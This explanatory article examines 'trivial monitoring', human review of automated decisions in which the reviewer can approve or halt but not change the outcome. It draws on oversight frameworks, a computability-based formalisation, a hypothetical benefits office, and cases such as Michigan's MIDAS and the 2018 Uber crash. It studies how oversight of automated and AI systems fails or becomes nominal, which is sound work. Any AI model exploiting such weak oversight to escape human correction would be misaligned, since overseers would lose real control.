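# Trivial Monitoring: Human Oversight Without the Power to Change an Automated Decision

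## Why are people placed inside automated decisions?

In trivial monitoring, a person watches or signs off an automated decision but cannot change its content; at most, the person can stop it. The practice is also called "rubber-stamping" or "token" review. Critics object to it because most people who hear that a human checks a machine's decisions assume that the human can correct a wrong one. Understanding that assumption requires knowing what an automated decision is, where a person can be placed in relation to it, and what people hope to gain by placing someone there.

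### Decisions and recommendations

Automated decision-making uses technical means to reach a decision about a person. An everyday example is a speeding fine based only on a speed camera's evidence. This example comes from the *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017) by the Article 29 Working Party, then the EU's advisory body on data protection.

The speed-camera case doesn't require artificial intelligence. The European Data Protection Supervisor's briefing *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) covers systems that run on predefined rules or programmed logic as well as those that learn from data. Simple systems can also do a lot of damage. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax-office income data with what welfare recipients had reported, and a mismatch often produced a debt notice.

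A decision-support system gives a recommendation or score and formally leaves the final decision to a person. For example, a bank may check a mortgage applicant's credit score and then have its staff consider the case before deciding. The same product may be offered with or without this kind of human decision. In the Article 29 Working Party's example of an online loan, a human may decide based on an automatically produced profile, or an algorithm may decide and send out the answer with no meaningful human assessment beforehand. An applicant who fills in a web form may not be able to tell which happened.

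The distinction between supporting a decision and automating it can also blur. A support system has already selected the relevant data and drawn inferences from them by the time a person sees its recommendation. The EDPS argues that if the person then accepts the recommendation mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated. Its example is a tool that police in Durham, England, began using in 2017 to sort suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decisions but frequently followed the tool. This suggests that they may have deferred to it but does not prove it, since an officer may follow a recommendation because it is right.

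### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and lawyers usually describe a person's position with the metaphor of a loop, the cycle that runs from incoming data to a decision. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, define the human in the loop as someone "involved in a single, particular algorithmic decision". A human on the loop oversees the process instead of taking part in each decision. If people do neither, they are off the loop, or out of it. A bank employee who decides a mortgage application is in the loop, a supervisor who watches automatic loan decisions on a dashboard is on it, and people are out of it when a system issues a speeding fine that nobody looks at.

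These labels have proved imprecise. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) observe that "in the loop" can describe both an annotator who labels training examples for a learning system and a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation, though the two have little in common. They propose sorting positions by their causal role, using a test that amounts to asking what happens if the person does nothing.

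A person is in the loop if no decision takes effect without them. Baum and Laux call this contribution constitutive and compare the person to a gate. A person is on the loop if the system produces its decision without them, but they can step in to prevent, modify or override it. Baum and Laux call this role corrective and compare the person to a switch.

The test distinguishes between two adjacent levels of an older scale of automation, which Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, the human has a limited time to veto before the computer acts. Although this is only one more small step towards machine authority on the scale, Baum and Laux consider it a change of kind, because a person who says nothing blocks the decision at level 5 and lets it through at level 6.

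A compulsory signature puts the signatory in the loop, however routine the signing has become, but does not make them an overseer. Human oversight ordinarily means monitoring an automated system, judging its outputs and intervening where needed. Baum and Laux describe this role as being on the loop, and call someone an overseer only if they are systematically prepared and positioned to monitor the process and to intervene so as to reduce its risks substantially. Someone who clicks "approve" on every case without judgment helps run the process but does not oversee it. One person can hold both roles. For example, the driver of a partly autonomous car sets the destination, which the car cannot do alone, and can also take over from the automatic driving. Baum and Laux accept such combinations but warn that running a process erodes the critical distance needed to oversee it.

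What a person can change also depends on when they step in. A person on the loop may watch live, review past decisions periodically, or set limits in advance, but only the live watcher can change a particular decision before it takes effect. A weekly audit may improve next month's decisions, but it comes too late to stop a refusal that has already been issued.

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month action research study, adopts the proposal and classes its own setting as periodic review. It is hard to say whether the wider field will follow, since the looser usage is well entrenched and many people would readily call a careful, compulsory reviewer an overseer.

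The causal test determines whether a decision waits for a person, but not what the person can do to the decision. This limit matters for trivial monitoring because a person can be in the loop or on the loop without having any say over the decision's content. A decision may require a signature even though the signatory has only one text to sign. Someone who can prevent an output counts as on the loop, even if a stop button is their only control.

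### What the person is supposed to add

Crootof and colleagues, drawing on a survey by Ben Green, count more than forty government policies that require some human involvement in or oversight of algorithmic decisions. In Europe, *Article 22* of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". *Article 14* of the EU AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, a June 2026 notice from the EEAS, this requirement will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to those embedded in products.

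Policymakers rarely say what they want the person to do. Crootof and colleagues regard this as a basic mistake, because nobody can judge whether a human has improved a system without knowing what the human was there for. They list nine possible roles. Arguments for human oversight rely mostly on four expectations.

The most obvious reason is to catch errors. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS that flagged claimants for fraud and sent questionnaires to mailboxes that people often did not check. If a claimant did not reply, the system began taking money from their wages and tax refunds, all without human involvement. A later audit found that 93 percent of these fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44 percent when a human reviewer took part. After a class action, the state committed to involving a person in every fraud determination.

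Crootof and colleagues present the case as a warning against leaving people out. The large gap between the two figures is consistent with reviewers having helped a good deal, but the comparison was not an experiment, and the cases that reached a reviewer may have differed from the rest to begin with. Even with review, 44 of every 100 people accused were wrongly accused.

People are also supposed to handle unusual cases, where an answer that would be right for most people is wrong. Crootof and colleagues imagine software that estimates the risk of a medical treatment on the assumption that blood transfusions are available. This is harmless for most patients, but it makes the estimate useless for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions, as a physician who knows the patient would see. The EDPS describes similar cases in welfare, where a claimant's income records conflict with the income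 they declared, or their hardship is undocumented. It recommends that systems alert a human operator to such claims and hand them over when necessary. It also warns against assuming that they will, because a system may have no way to pass on a case even when its uncertainty is high.

A third expectation is that institutions should treat people with respect when making important decisions about them. The legal scholar Lee Bygrave worries that a person's "data shadow", the image that records give of them, may displace the person. Crootof and colleagues distinguish a strong and a weak form of the argument. In the strong form, a human decision-maker makes the decision more humane simply by being human. In the weak form, the human has to do something for the person affected, such as consider their individual circumstances or give them a chance to contest the result. A clerk who can only sign the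 decision might satisfy the strong form, though this seems unlikely to comfort the claimant. The weak form requires a clerk who can act on what the claimant says.

Respect is closely related to legitimacy, since people accept a decision more readily when someone gives them reasons for it. Crootof and colleagues cite a study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman in which the perceived legitimacy of a legal decision fell as AI involvement rose, although how an organisation had gathered its data mattered far more. Crootof and colleagues add that a human presence could make a decision look more legitimate whether or not the human's reasons are good.

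Finally, somebody should answer for the result. Crootof and colleagues think it may be fair to hold the human responsible if they have "the power, information, judgment, and time to make the final decision". A physician who is free to reject a software recommendation may fit that description. But institutions can also assign responsibility to someone who lacks all four.

Some of the remaining roles have little to do with better decisions. A person may be there to slow a process down, to preserve a job, or to act as what Crootof and colleagues call a stand-in, whose presence shows that somebody has done something about automation. They suspect that many humans in the loop are currently stand-ins, but they offer no count. Counting them would be difficult because a stand-in and a real reviewer can hold the same position and produce the same paperwork.

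Even a person with a clear task and the power to perform it may do it badly, and can make a system worse by trusting it too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for, or heeding, contrary evidence. *Human supervision and decision-support systems* (Barot, 2024), a literature review for the French data protection authority, describes the opposite error in forecasting experiments, where people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes turned to human forecasts instead, although the human error rate was up to twice as high.

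Both failings are possible only when the reviewer has a choice. Automation bias can explain why a reviewer let a bad recommendation pass only if the reviewer could have rejected it. If the reviewer had no means of changing the recommendation, training them to be more sceptical would not help the person affected by the decision.

### The clerk at the last step

A hypothetical benefits office decides 10,000 claims a year with a system it bought from a software company. The company is the provider, the body that develops or supplies a system. The office is the deployer, the body that uses it. Both influence what the staff can do, the provider through the controls it builds into the screen and the deployer through its instructions for using them.

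The system compares each claim with the office's records and the eligibility rules, then grants or refuses the benefit. It gets 9,700 claims right and 300 wrong, refusing some people who qualify and paying some who do not. A clerk sits at the last step, before the letter goes out.

The clerk sees 40 decisions on each of the year's 250 working days, and on average slightly more than one of the 40 is wrong. The screen doesn't show which decisions are wrong. The clerk is in the loop, in Baum and Laux's sense, if no letter leaves without the clerk's approval, and on the loop if the letters leave at five o'clock unless the clerk holds one back. Either way, the office can truthfully tell claimants that a person sees every decision.

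The claimants have not yet been told what the clerk can do. The clerk's screen may have a field for entering a different decision, only a "confirm" button, or a "confirm" button and a second one that halts the process and leaves the claim undecided. A visitor to the office would see the same desk and the same stack of claims in each case. For the claimants, the clerk's presence matters only if it changes some of the 300 wrong decisions.

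## What exactly is trivial monitoring?

Whether the clerk can change any of the 300 wrong decisions depends on the office's procedure. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes such procedures using computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what step-by-step methods can and can't work out. The peer-reviewed version (Chiodo et al., 2026) appeared in the proceedings of the International Conference on Learning Representations. Chiodo and colleagues wanted a definition of "human in the loop" that would be hard to satisfy in name only, because a company can apply the term to almost any arrangement.

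### A program that consults a person

The central tool is the oracle machine. It is an ordinary program that follows fixed rules, except that at certain points it writes down a question, waits, and continues with whatever answer comes back. Mathematicians call the source of the answers an oracle and ignore how it produces them. In the benefits office, the program stands for the decision procedure and the oracle stands for the clerk.

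Calling the clerk an oracle means only that the designers can't dictate the clerk's answers and have to build a procedure that copes with them. The clerk doesn't have to be wise or even consistent, and may be tired, answer differently in the afternoon than in the morning, or be several people working shifts. Chiodo and colleagues point out that if the designers could predict what the clerk would say, they could program the answer and do without the clerk.

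All the ways a single claim could go can be drawn as a tree. The tree splits wherever the program queries the clerk, with one branch for each possible answer. Every branch ends in an output, which here is a letter granting or refusing the benefit. A query is real if the answer changes which letters are still possible. If all the branches end in the same letter, the query isn't real, and Chiodo and colleagues call this an "all roads lead to Rome" scenario.

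The definition also includes two rules. First, an unrequested intervention counts as an answer to a query, so it makes no difference whether the clerk responds to a prompt or interrupts. Second, the clerk may enter an emergency stop at any query, which halts the program at once with no output. The possibility of stopping does not count as an output when determining whether a query is real.

In trivial monitoring, a program queries a person, but none of the queries is real, meaning that the answers never affect the outcome of a completed process. Suppose a program decides claims and consults a clerk, and let T(x, f) be the letter sent on claim x when the clerk is f. Under trivial monitoring, T(x, f) = T(x, g) for every claim x and any two clerks f and g who let the process finish. Replacing a careful clerk with a careless one would not change any letter that went out. The program defines a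 total function, which assigns an output to every input, and this function does not depend on the person. Trivial monitoring differs from having people out of the loop, where the program never consults anyone and nobody can intervene.

Nobody can tell whether a query is real by looking at that query alone. Chiodo and colleagues give the example of a program that tries to guess a whole number n, the sum of two unknown whole numbers, m and k. Its first query is whether m is even. The answer rules out no value of n, because k could be any whole number. Its second query is whether k is even, and together the two answers determine whether n is odd or even. Only the second query is real, but it would be useless without the first. Similarly, a clerk's note about a claimant's rent might have no effect until a later question about income makes it relevant.

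The example also shows that the definition is somewhat loose. In one formulation, a query is real if the tree forks there and more than one output can follow, which would make the question about m real as well. The two readings can therefore give different counts of real queries, but trivial monitoring is the same under both, because under either reading, if no query is real, only one output was possible.

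### Endpoint action and involved interaction

Chiodo and colleagues contrast trivial monitoring with two setups in which the person's answers affect the output, using a route planner to illustrate all three.

In the trivial version, a driver enters a starting point and a destination, and the program displays one route, which the driver can take or ignore. These entries are inputs to the calculation, which are separate from queries in the model. A clerk who only types in a claimant's income would be in a similar position. A typing error could change the letter, but the clerk would still have no say in how the system used the figure.

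In an endpoint action, the program makes exactly one real query, at the end, and the person's answer is the output. For example, a navigation program displays several routes with labels such as "fastest" and "most fuel efficient", and the driver picks one. Chiodo and colleagues put the security checks at the Melbourne Cricket Ground in this class, because scanners flag visitors who may be carrying weapons and guards then make the final inspection. In April 2025 the guards had a real query and answered it badly. The scanners flagged two men who were carrying firearms, but the guards let them in without passing a metal-detecting wand over them.

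In an involved interaction, the driver starts with "I want to visit my sibling". The program asks when the driver is travelling, what they need to bring and whether anyone is coming along. Each answer may determine the next question, and the number of questions isn't fixed in advance. The program may then give a route, or it may suggest taking the train, waiting until nearer the sibling's birthday, or staying at home because of the weather.

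These setups correspond to two kinds of reduction. A reduction is a way of solving one problem with help from someone who can solve another. In a many-one reduction, the program may consult the helper only once, at the end, and must pass on the answer unchanged. In a Turing reduction, the program may consult the helper as often as necessary, choose each question based on earlier answers, and do further work on the replies. Suppose the helper can say only whether a claimant is disqualified, and the office wants to know whether the claimant qualifies. In a Turing reduction, the program can ask the helper and reverse the answer, which it can't do in a many-one reduction.

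Every many-one reduction is also a Turing reduction, so computer scientists usually regard a Turing reduction as the weaker claim, because one is easier to find. Chiodo and colleagues instead treat the oracle as fixed, since an office has to work with the clerk it employs, whose ability is limited. With the same clerk, a procedure that allows repeated consultation can solve more problems than one that allows a single answer at the end. They conclude that involved interaction has the greatest potential for safety, because the person sees more of the intermediate steps and has more chances to spot a fault.

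This structural argument shows what more consultation makes possible but leaves open whether real clerks would benefit. Chiodo and colleagues expect long interactions to cause fatigue and accumulated bias, and they accept that extra forks make a process harder to predict and its results harder to trace to a cause.

Many ordinary arrangements also fall between the types. Suppose the benefits system prompts the clerk to say whether a deposit in a claimant's account was a gift or wages, and then calculates the entitlement. That is a real query, but it isn't an endpoint action, because the answer is not the output, and it isn't an involved interaction, because there is only one question. Chiodo and colleagues deliberately leave such cases aside to study the extremes.

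A fixed questionnaire is another intermediate case. Twenty yes-or-no questions fixed in advance are mathematically equivalent to one question at the end with 2^20 possible answers, slightly more than a million, and no clerk could choose sensibly among that many. The equivalence holds for abstract oracles, and the authors use it to warn that a setup's mathematical type is not all that matters.

### The clerk's three screens

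If the clerk's screen has a field for entering a different decision, the setup is an endpoint action. The system does its work, the clerk answers one real query, and the answer goes out in the letter. If the screen has only the "confirm" and halt buttons, the setup is trivial monitoring, because the clerk can stop the letter from going out but can't change the decision in it.

A case where the clerk has only a "confirm" button is harder to classify, because the clerk's power depends on what happens when they don't press the button. If the letter waits, the clerk can stop it by not confirming, and so has the same power as a colleague with a halt button. If the letters go out at five o'clock regardless, the button does nothing. Both cases are trivial monitoring, but the difference might matter a good deal to a claimant.

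People often use "rubber-stamping" for three kinds of reviewer without distinguishing them. A monitor with no power presses a button that has no effect on the decision. A stop-only monitor can hold a decision back but can't replace or amend it. A nominal reviewer has the formal power to change decisions but in practice passes them on unchanged.

The nominal reviewer differs from the other two, who can't change a letter's content however diligent they are, because the software or the office's rules prevent it. The nominal reviewer is limited by how they work, or by the time and encouragement the office gives them. Another clerk with the same screen might send out different letters. So in the formal sense, a nominal reviewer has a real query and is not a trivial monitor, even if they haven't changed a decision in ten years.

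If every letter in a year matches the system's proposal, the clerk's button may have been disconnected, or the clerk may have only been able to stop letters and never did, or may have had full power over the decisions and never used it.

### Slipping back through a fixed cut-off

An endpoint action can also become trivial monitoring. Suppose the benefits system stops proposing decisions and instead gives each claimant a score from 0 to 100, leaving the clerk to decide. If the clerk starts granting every claim that scores 60 or more and refusing the rest, the score alone determines which letter the claimant receives. The program and clerk together then behave as a total function, and the program could apply the cut-off itself.

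Chiodo and colleagues call this slipping back to trivial monitoring, and they interpret the SCHUFA judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, about banks that relied on a credit score, as an example. This seems right as a description of what happens to claimants, because a person scoring 55 gets the same refusal whether a clerk or a program applies the threshold.

This doesn't follow quite so directly from the definition, though, because whether a query is real depends on the answers the clerk could give. A clerk who follows a cut-off out of habit could still grant a claim that scores 55 tomorrow, so the fork in the tree remains and the clerk is a nominal reviewer. If a manager has imposed the cut-off and the system rejects any decision that departs from it, it makes sense to treat the rule as part of the procedure. The fork then disappears, and the clerk is a trivial monitor despite behaving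 in the same way.

Chiodo and colleagues do not draw this line, but their account of the oracle suggests a reply. The person is there to contribute something that the designers could not reduce to a rule, and a clerk who mechanically applies a threshold does not do this. That is a good reason to worry about the habitual clerk. But the reply makes the classification depend on conduct as well as design, so a setup could change type from one week to the next even if the software stayed the same.

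As a protection, they propose asking the person more questions during the process, including some without a yes-or-no answer. A loan officer might have to say what information should stand in for a missing credit history, which is harder to do without thinking than approving a score. They concede that such questions might also be answerable by rule.

### Does stopping count?

The most debatable part of the definition is the rule that stopping the system does not count as an outcome. The rule has a sensible rationale, since many machines have an off switch, and if using it counted as an outcome, anyone beside the switch would seem to share in the decision. The rule also suits many ordinary claims. If a clerk halts a wrongful refusal of a new benefit, the claimant still has no money and now has no decision to contest.

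It works less well when the system is about to take something away. Suppose a claimant correctly receives 400 euros a month, and the system wrongly decides to cut this to 250 euros. If the clerk halts the process, there is no output and the payments continue at 400 euros, just as they would have after a correct decision.

An engineer could also describe the clerk's screen as a choice between "cut the benefit" and "leave it as it is". On that description, there are two outputs, the query is real, and the setup is an endpoint action, even though the screen and the clerk are the same. The classification depends on whether leaving the benefit alone counts as a decision. The formal model does not settle this because it treats every halt as the same absence of output, whereas the effect of a halt on a claimant depends on what happens to them in the meantime.

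Chiodo and colleagues recognise that stopping can matter, and mention that a gatekeeper at the end of a process may have a crucial safety role. They also observe that common designs let the person correct a task but not abort it, which requires the person to be as capable as the machine. A stop button lets someone block a decision they can see is wrong, even if they can't work out the right one.

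Baum and Laux go further and classify someone who can only block an output as "on the loop". They add that a watcher who deliberately lets a good decision pass makes no causal difference to that decision, but watching still serves a purpose because the watcher would have blocked a defective one.

The two schemes are compatible. Baum and Laux are concerned with whether a person can affect what happens, while the definition of trivial monitoring concerns whether that person can affect the content of the decision. A stop-only monitor may be able to affect what happens without being able to change the decision's content, so the label "trivial" does not mean that the monitor can do nothing for the person affected.

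Whether oversight counts as trivial monitoring depends heavily on where one draws the boundary of the process, as the main example from Chiodo and colleagues shows. In March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber struck and killed a pedestrian. An Uber employee sat at the wheel and could brake or steer, either of which would switch off the automatic driving. Chiodo and colleagues call this trivial monitoring because the employee could not change the system's decision-making in more complex ways.

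That fits their definition poorly, because steering changes where the car goes, which is surely part of the output. The classification could hold if the automatic process ended when the employee touched the wheel and manual driving was a separate process. But then a clerk who halts the system and writes a different letter by hand would also be a trivial monitor, and most people would call that an override. The employee had the power to change the output, and the problem was mainly too little time to use it, since the system gave its first warning 0.2 seconds before impact.

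Baum and Laux acknowledge a similar dependence in their own scheme. In their example, a car needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, chooses its route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency too quickly for anyone to step in, so the driver's role differs from one process to the next. Likewise, if the benefits office passes every halted claim to a caseworker who decides it afresh, the process as a whole contains a real query, even though the clerk with the halt button never answers it.

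### What the test lets through

Chiodo and colleagues discuss several ways an arrangement can seem to involve humans more than it does. Their definition works better for some of these than for others.

A program might ask the clerk "What is 1+1?" and use the answer in its calculation. The query is real if typing 3 would change the letter, but it is pointless because the program could do the sum itself. A clerk could therefore answer real queries without exercising any judgment. The paper acknowledges that such questions may fall short of legal standards that call for "meaningful" or "effective" human input.

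A program might instead ask something that does require judgment, such as whether a family faces hardship, and then ignore the reply. Chiodo and colleagues describe this as a setup with real queries whose answers the machine disregards, but by their own definition, a query isn't real if the reply makes no difference to the letter. The arrangement is therefore trivial monitoring, even though it looks like more substantial oversight. The definition classifies this case correctly, but the clerk may have no way to know that it applies.

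They also consider a program that does the opposite of what the person says, and they condemn it as immoral if the designers intended it. Such a query still counts as real because the clerk's answer determines the letter, even though the program reverses the clerk's choice. The definition requires only that the output depend on the answer, not that it do so in the way the person intended.

An auditor can show that a query is real by finding one claim on which two different answers produce different letters. Showing that no query is real is harder, because the auditor has to rule out such a difference for every claim and every combination of answers. Testing a sample of claims helps, but even if no letter changes in the sample, one could still change for a claim that nobody tested.

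The definition tells a regulator precisely what to look for, but proving that a setup belongs to one of the better types is also hard. For an endpoint action, this means showing that the program always reaches a real query before it finishes, and that it could not have produced its result alone. Chiodo and colleagues note that it is easy to show there is a human in the loop, since someone only has to say so, but much harder to show how much that human will have to do.

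### Earlier names for the same worry

Concern about trivial monitoring predates its formal definition. Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, coined the term "quasi-automation" for including humans as "a basic rubber-stamping mechanism" in an otherwise fully automated decision system. Wagner later told a Canadian parliamentary committee that somebody looks at the result for three to five seconds, and the organisation then announces that a human decided (openparliament.ca).

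Quasi-automation is a matter of degree. In Wagner's account, a process is more likely to be quasi-automated when the person has less time, training, support and information, and has to adapt more to the system. A heavy share of legal liability is also a sign of quasi-automation, because it suggests the person is there to take the blame. The person should also have the authority to change decisions and use it regularly.

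Wagner argues that a person who almost always agrees with the machine very probably has too little agency. Such agreement is a reason to look more closely, but it is weak evidence unless one also knows how often the machine is wrong. The benefits system is right on 97 percent of claims, so even a perfect reviewer would agree with it 97 times in 100. The more accurate the system is, the harder it is to use agreement rates to tell a perfect reviewer from one who accepts every decision without checking.

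Two of Wagner's cases show how quasi-automation differs from trivial monitoring. In one, a program uses booking records and social media data to pick out airline passengers for border police to search. The officers may in theory ignore a suggestion, but Wagner argues that in practice they can't, partly because the police use the searches to check whether the program works. If that is right, the officers come close to having no real query. But the evidence is thin and rests partly on conversations with people who know the system.

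The other case is content moderation at Facebook, where low-paid workers had a few seconds to judge each item that users and algorithms had flagged. Wagner also treats this as quasi-automation. But a moderator could decide with a click whether a picture stayed up, so the click was a real query, even if a hurried one. Wagner's term covers both nominal reviewers and people without enough time to think, while the formal definition of trivial monitoring, strictly applied, covers only the nominal reviewers.

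*Strange Loops* (Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser, 2019) looks at the problem from the point of view of the person affected. It separates whether a human is actually in the loop from whether one appears to be, which gives four combinations. Manifest humanity means that a human is involved and appears to be. Full automation means that no human is involved and none appears to be. Faux automation is a system that looks automatic but relies on hidden people, as when the expenses app Expensify had human workers transcribe receipts that customers thought a machine was reading.

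The remaining combination, in which a human seems to be in the loop but isn't, is skeuomorphic humanity. A skeuomorph is a design feature that survives as decoration after it has lost its function, like the shutter click of a phone camera. The person in such a system may also be only decorative. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues describe a driver who tries to register a car and learns that the insurance card must be on paper, not on a phone. The clerk at the licensing office sympathises but has no authority to make an exception. Because the clerk is human, the driver may well expect that a good enough argument could change the result, and wastes effort on someone who can't act on it.

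Brennan-Marquez and colleagues equate skeuomorphic humanity with Wagner's quasi-automation, but the two only partly overlap. Skeuomorphic humanity also includes chatbots that pass for people, which have no human reviewer. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues also set a low bar for meaningful influence. A person who can move a case up or down a queue may meet it without affecting the content of any decision.

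The four schemes classify the clerk in the benefits office as follows. Where a cell is uncertain, the scheme's definition doesn't settle the case.

| What the clerk can do | Chiodo and colleagues | Baum and Laux | Wagner | Brennan-Marquez and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press a button that has no effect | Trivial monitoring | Neither in nor on the loop | Quasi-automation | Skeuomorphic humanity |
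| Halt a decision but not change it | Trivial monitoring | In the loop if approval is compulsory, otherwise on it | Probably quasi-automation | Uncertain: halting may be meaningful influence |
| Enter a different decision, but never does | Endpoint action, unless a fixed rule has taken over | In the loop if approval is compulsory, otherwise on it | Probably quasi-automation | Uncertain: the clerk has discretion but doesn't exercise it |
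| Enter a different decision, and does so when needed | Endpoint action | In the loop if approval is compulsory, otherwise on it | Not quasi-automation, given enough time, training and information | Manifest humanity |

Under all four schemes, the clerk with the disconnected button contributes nothing to the decision. The schemes differ on the stop-only monitor and the nominal reviewer, so calling either a "rubber stamp" leaves out whether the clerk lacks the power to change a letter or has it but doesn't use it.

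## Why does a person who cannot change the decision not prevent harm?

To protect a claimant from a wrong decision, the clerk has to notice the error and act on it, and the action has to change the result. In trivial monitoring, the clerk's action never changes the result. Even if the clerk spots the error at once and uses every option on the screen, the claimant will receive either the same decision letter or no letter at all.

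### Counting the errors that remain

A short formula shows how much each link matters. Let e be the share of the system's decisions that are wrong, and d the chance that the clerk notices an error. Let a be the chance that noticing an error leads to a corrected result. It covers both the clerk's willingness to act and the effect of the act, so it is zero if either is missing. Finally, let w be the rate at which the clerk spoils decisions that were right. Then:

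Share of wrong decisions left = e(1 − d·a) + (1 − e)·w

The first term counts the system's errors that survive the review, and the second counts the new errors that the clerk introduces.

The benefits office makes 10,000 decisions a year, 300 of them wrong, so e is 0.03. If the clerk can't change a decision, a is 0 and the first term is e, whatever the value of d. The clerk can't make a right decision wrong either, so w is also 0. All 300 errors remain, however skilled or attentive the clerk is.

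Now suppose the clerk can enter a different decision and corrects every error they notice (a = 1), notices 60 percent of errors (d = 0.6), and wrongly changes one right decision in 200 (w = 0.005). The clerk corrects 180 of the 300 errors and leaves 120, but also wrongly changes about 49 of the 9,700 right decisions, so about 169 wrong letters go out.

Partial authority prevents less harm than full authority. If a manager has to countersign every change and approves half of them at random, both a and w are halved, and about 234 wrong letters go out.

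Because d and a are multiplied, how much a more alert clerk helps depends on the clerk's power to change decisions. Training that raises d from 0.6 to 0.9 would let the clerk correct another 90 errors a year if a = 1, and none if a = 0.

These values of d and w are only illustrative. The formula also gives every error the same weight, so a wrongly refused rent payment counts as much as a ten-euro overpayment. This matters for a clerk who can stop decisions but not correct them.

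### When stopping is enough

A stop-only monitor never replaces a wrong decision with a right one, so a = 0. But stopping a decision can prevent harm without correcting it. Chiodo and colleagues note that Crootof, Kaminski and Price make this argument about people who sign off on decisions at the end of a process.

They are right about many cases. Michigan's MIDAS system took money from the wages of people it had wrongly flagged for fraud. Someone with only the power to stop the system could have prevented those deductions without working out what each claimant was owed.

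The calculation can include this by replacing a with s, the chance that noticing an error leads to a stop in time, and adding h, the harm that a stopped case still causes as a fraction of the harm the wrong decision would have caused. The harm left from the system's errors is then e(1 − d·s·(1 − h)). Stopping is as good as correcting if h is 0 and achieves nothing if h is 1. If waiting is worse than the mistake, h is greater than 1. For example, a claimant whose benefit is ten euros too low would probably rather receive the wrong amount today than be evicted while waiting for the right one.

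Suppose 200 of the office's 300 errors are wrongful refusals and 100 are payments to people who don't qualify. A clerk who can stop decisions but not change them, and who notices 60 percent of each kind of error, halts 120 refusals and 60 payments. The office keeps the money from the 60 payments, but the 120 claimants are no better off until somebody decides their claims again. If the clerk also halts one correct decision in 200, about 49 other people wait unnecessarily.

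Stopping a process also takes time. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial plants and aircraft, Bainbridge (1983) argued that manual shutdown is usable if the process can be left for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. An aircraft in flight can't simply be shut down, because it has to be kept stable. Bainbridge thought that failures that unfold within a few seconds require a reliable automatic response, and that if this was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, the process should not be built.

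A benefits office usually has days to stop a letter. A car may leave its driver only a few seconds.

### The Uber crash in seconds

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Uber's self-driving test car hit and killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

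| Seconds before impact | What the automated system did | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Drove normally | Looked down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detected the pedestrian by radar and classified her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "other" and "vehicle", and predicted no collision | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Reclassified her as a bicycle, still not in the car's path | Still looking down |
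| 1.5 | Classified her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognised an emergency, then held back braking for one second without an alert | Still looking down |
| About 1 | Continued to hold back braking | Looked up at the road |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually | Had not yet taken control |
| 0.02 | Switched off when the operator steered | Turned the wheel, at 39 miles per hour |

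The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

Each time the system changed its classification of the pedestrian, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, which is partly why it failed to predict her path. It also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had added the one-second braking delay because it feared false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, and it relied on the operator to take over in a real emergency.

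The alert came far too late to help, but an attentive driver would not have needed it. The NTSB estimated that such a driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start responding. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, and full braking within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped it in time. The operator was streaming a TV show on her phone. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its operators and lack of protection against complacency among the contributing factors.

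The trivial monitoring label that Chiodo and colleagues give this arrangement fits poorly, because the operator could brake or steer at any moment. When an oncoming vehicle entered the lane on another of Uber's test drives, the operator took the wheel, steered away and hit a parked car. That wasn't a good outcome, but it differed from the one the system was heading for.

In terms of the formula, the Tempe crash was mainly a failure of d. For an operator watching the road four seconds before impact, a would have been high, because noticing the pedestrian would probably have led to an effective response. Trivial monitoring better describes the last second. The operator still had the same controls when she looked up, but the NTSB concluded that she could no longer avoid the collision. The value of a can therefore fall almost to zero while a person's formal powers stay the same.

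### Can anyone monitor a system better than themselves?

The operator was responsible for her distraction, but the NTSB also called it a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to watch a system too little because it rarely fails. Bainbridge had explained 35 years earlier why people find it hard to monitor such a system even when they try.

One reason is that people struggle to stay attentive when very little happens. Citing studies of vigilance, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective visual attention on such a source for more than about half an hour. An automatic alarm can take over the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A clerk who has to tick a box marked "reviewed" can probably do that without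 taking in the decision either.

Bainbridge thought a second problem was more serious, and concluded that it gave the operator "an impossible task". A company installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it works properly. If the rules for a decision can be fully specified, a computer can apply them faster than a person, to more factors and with greater precision. The operator therefore can't check in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. But if the company uses the computer because human judgment was inadequate, it isn't clear what the operator should base that judgment on.

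*The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates the argument and adds that monitors must be skilled, because otherwise they wouldn't know what they were looking at or what to look for.

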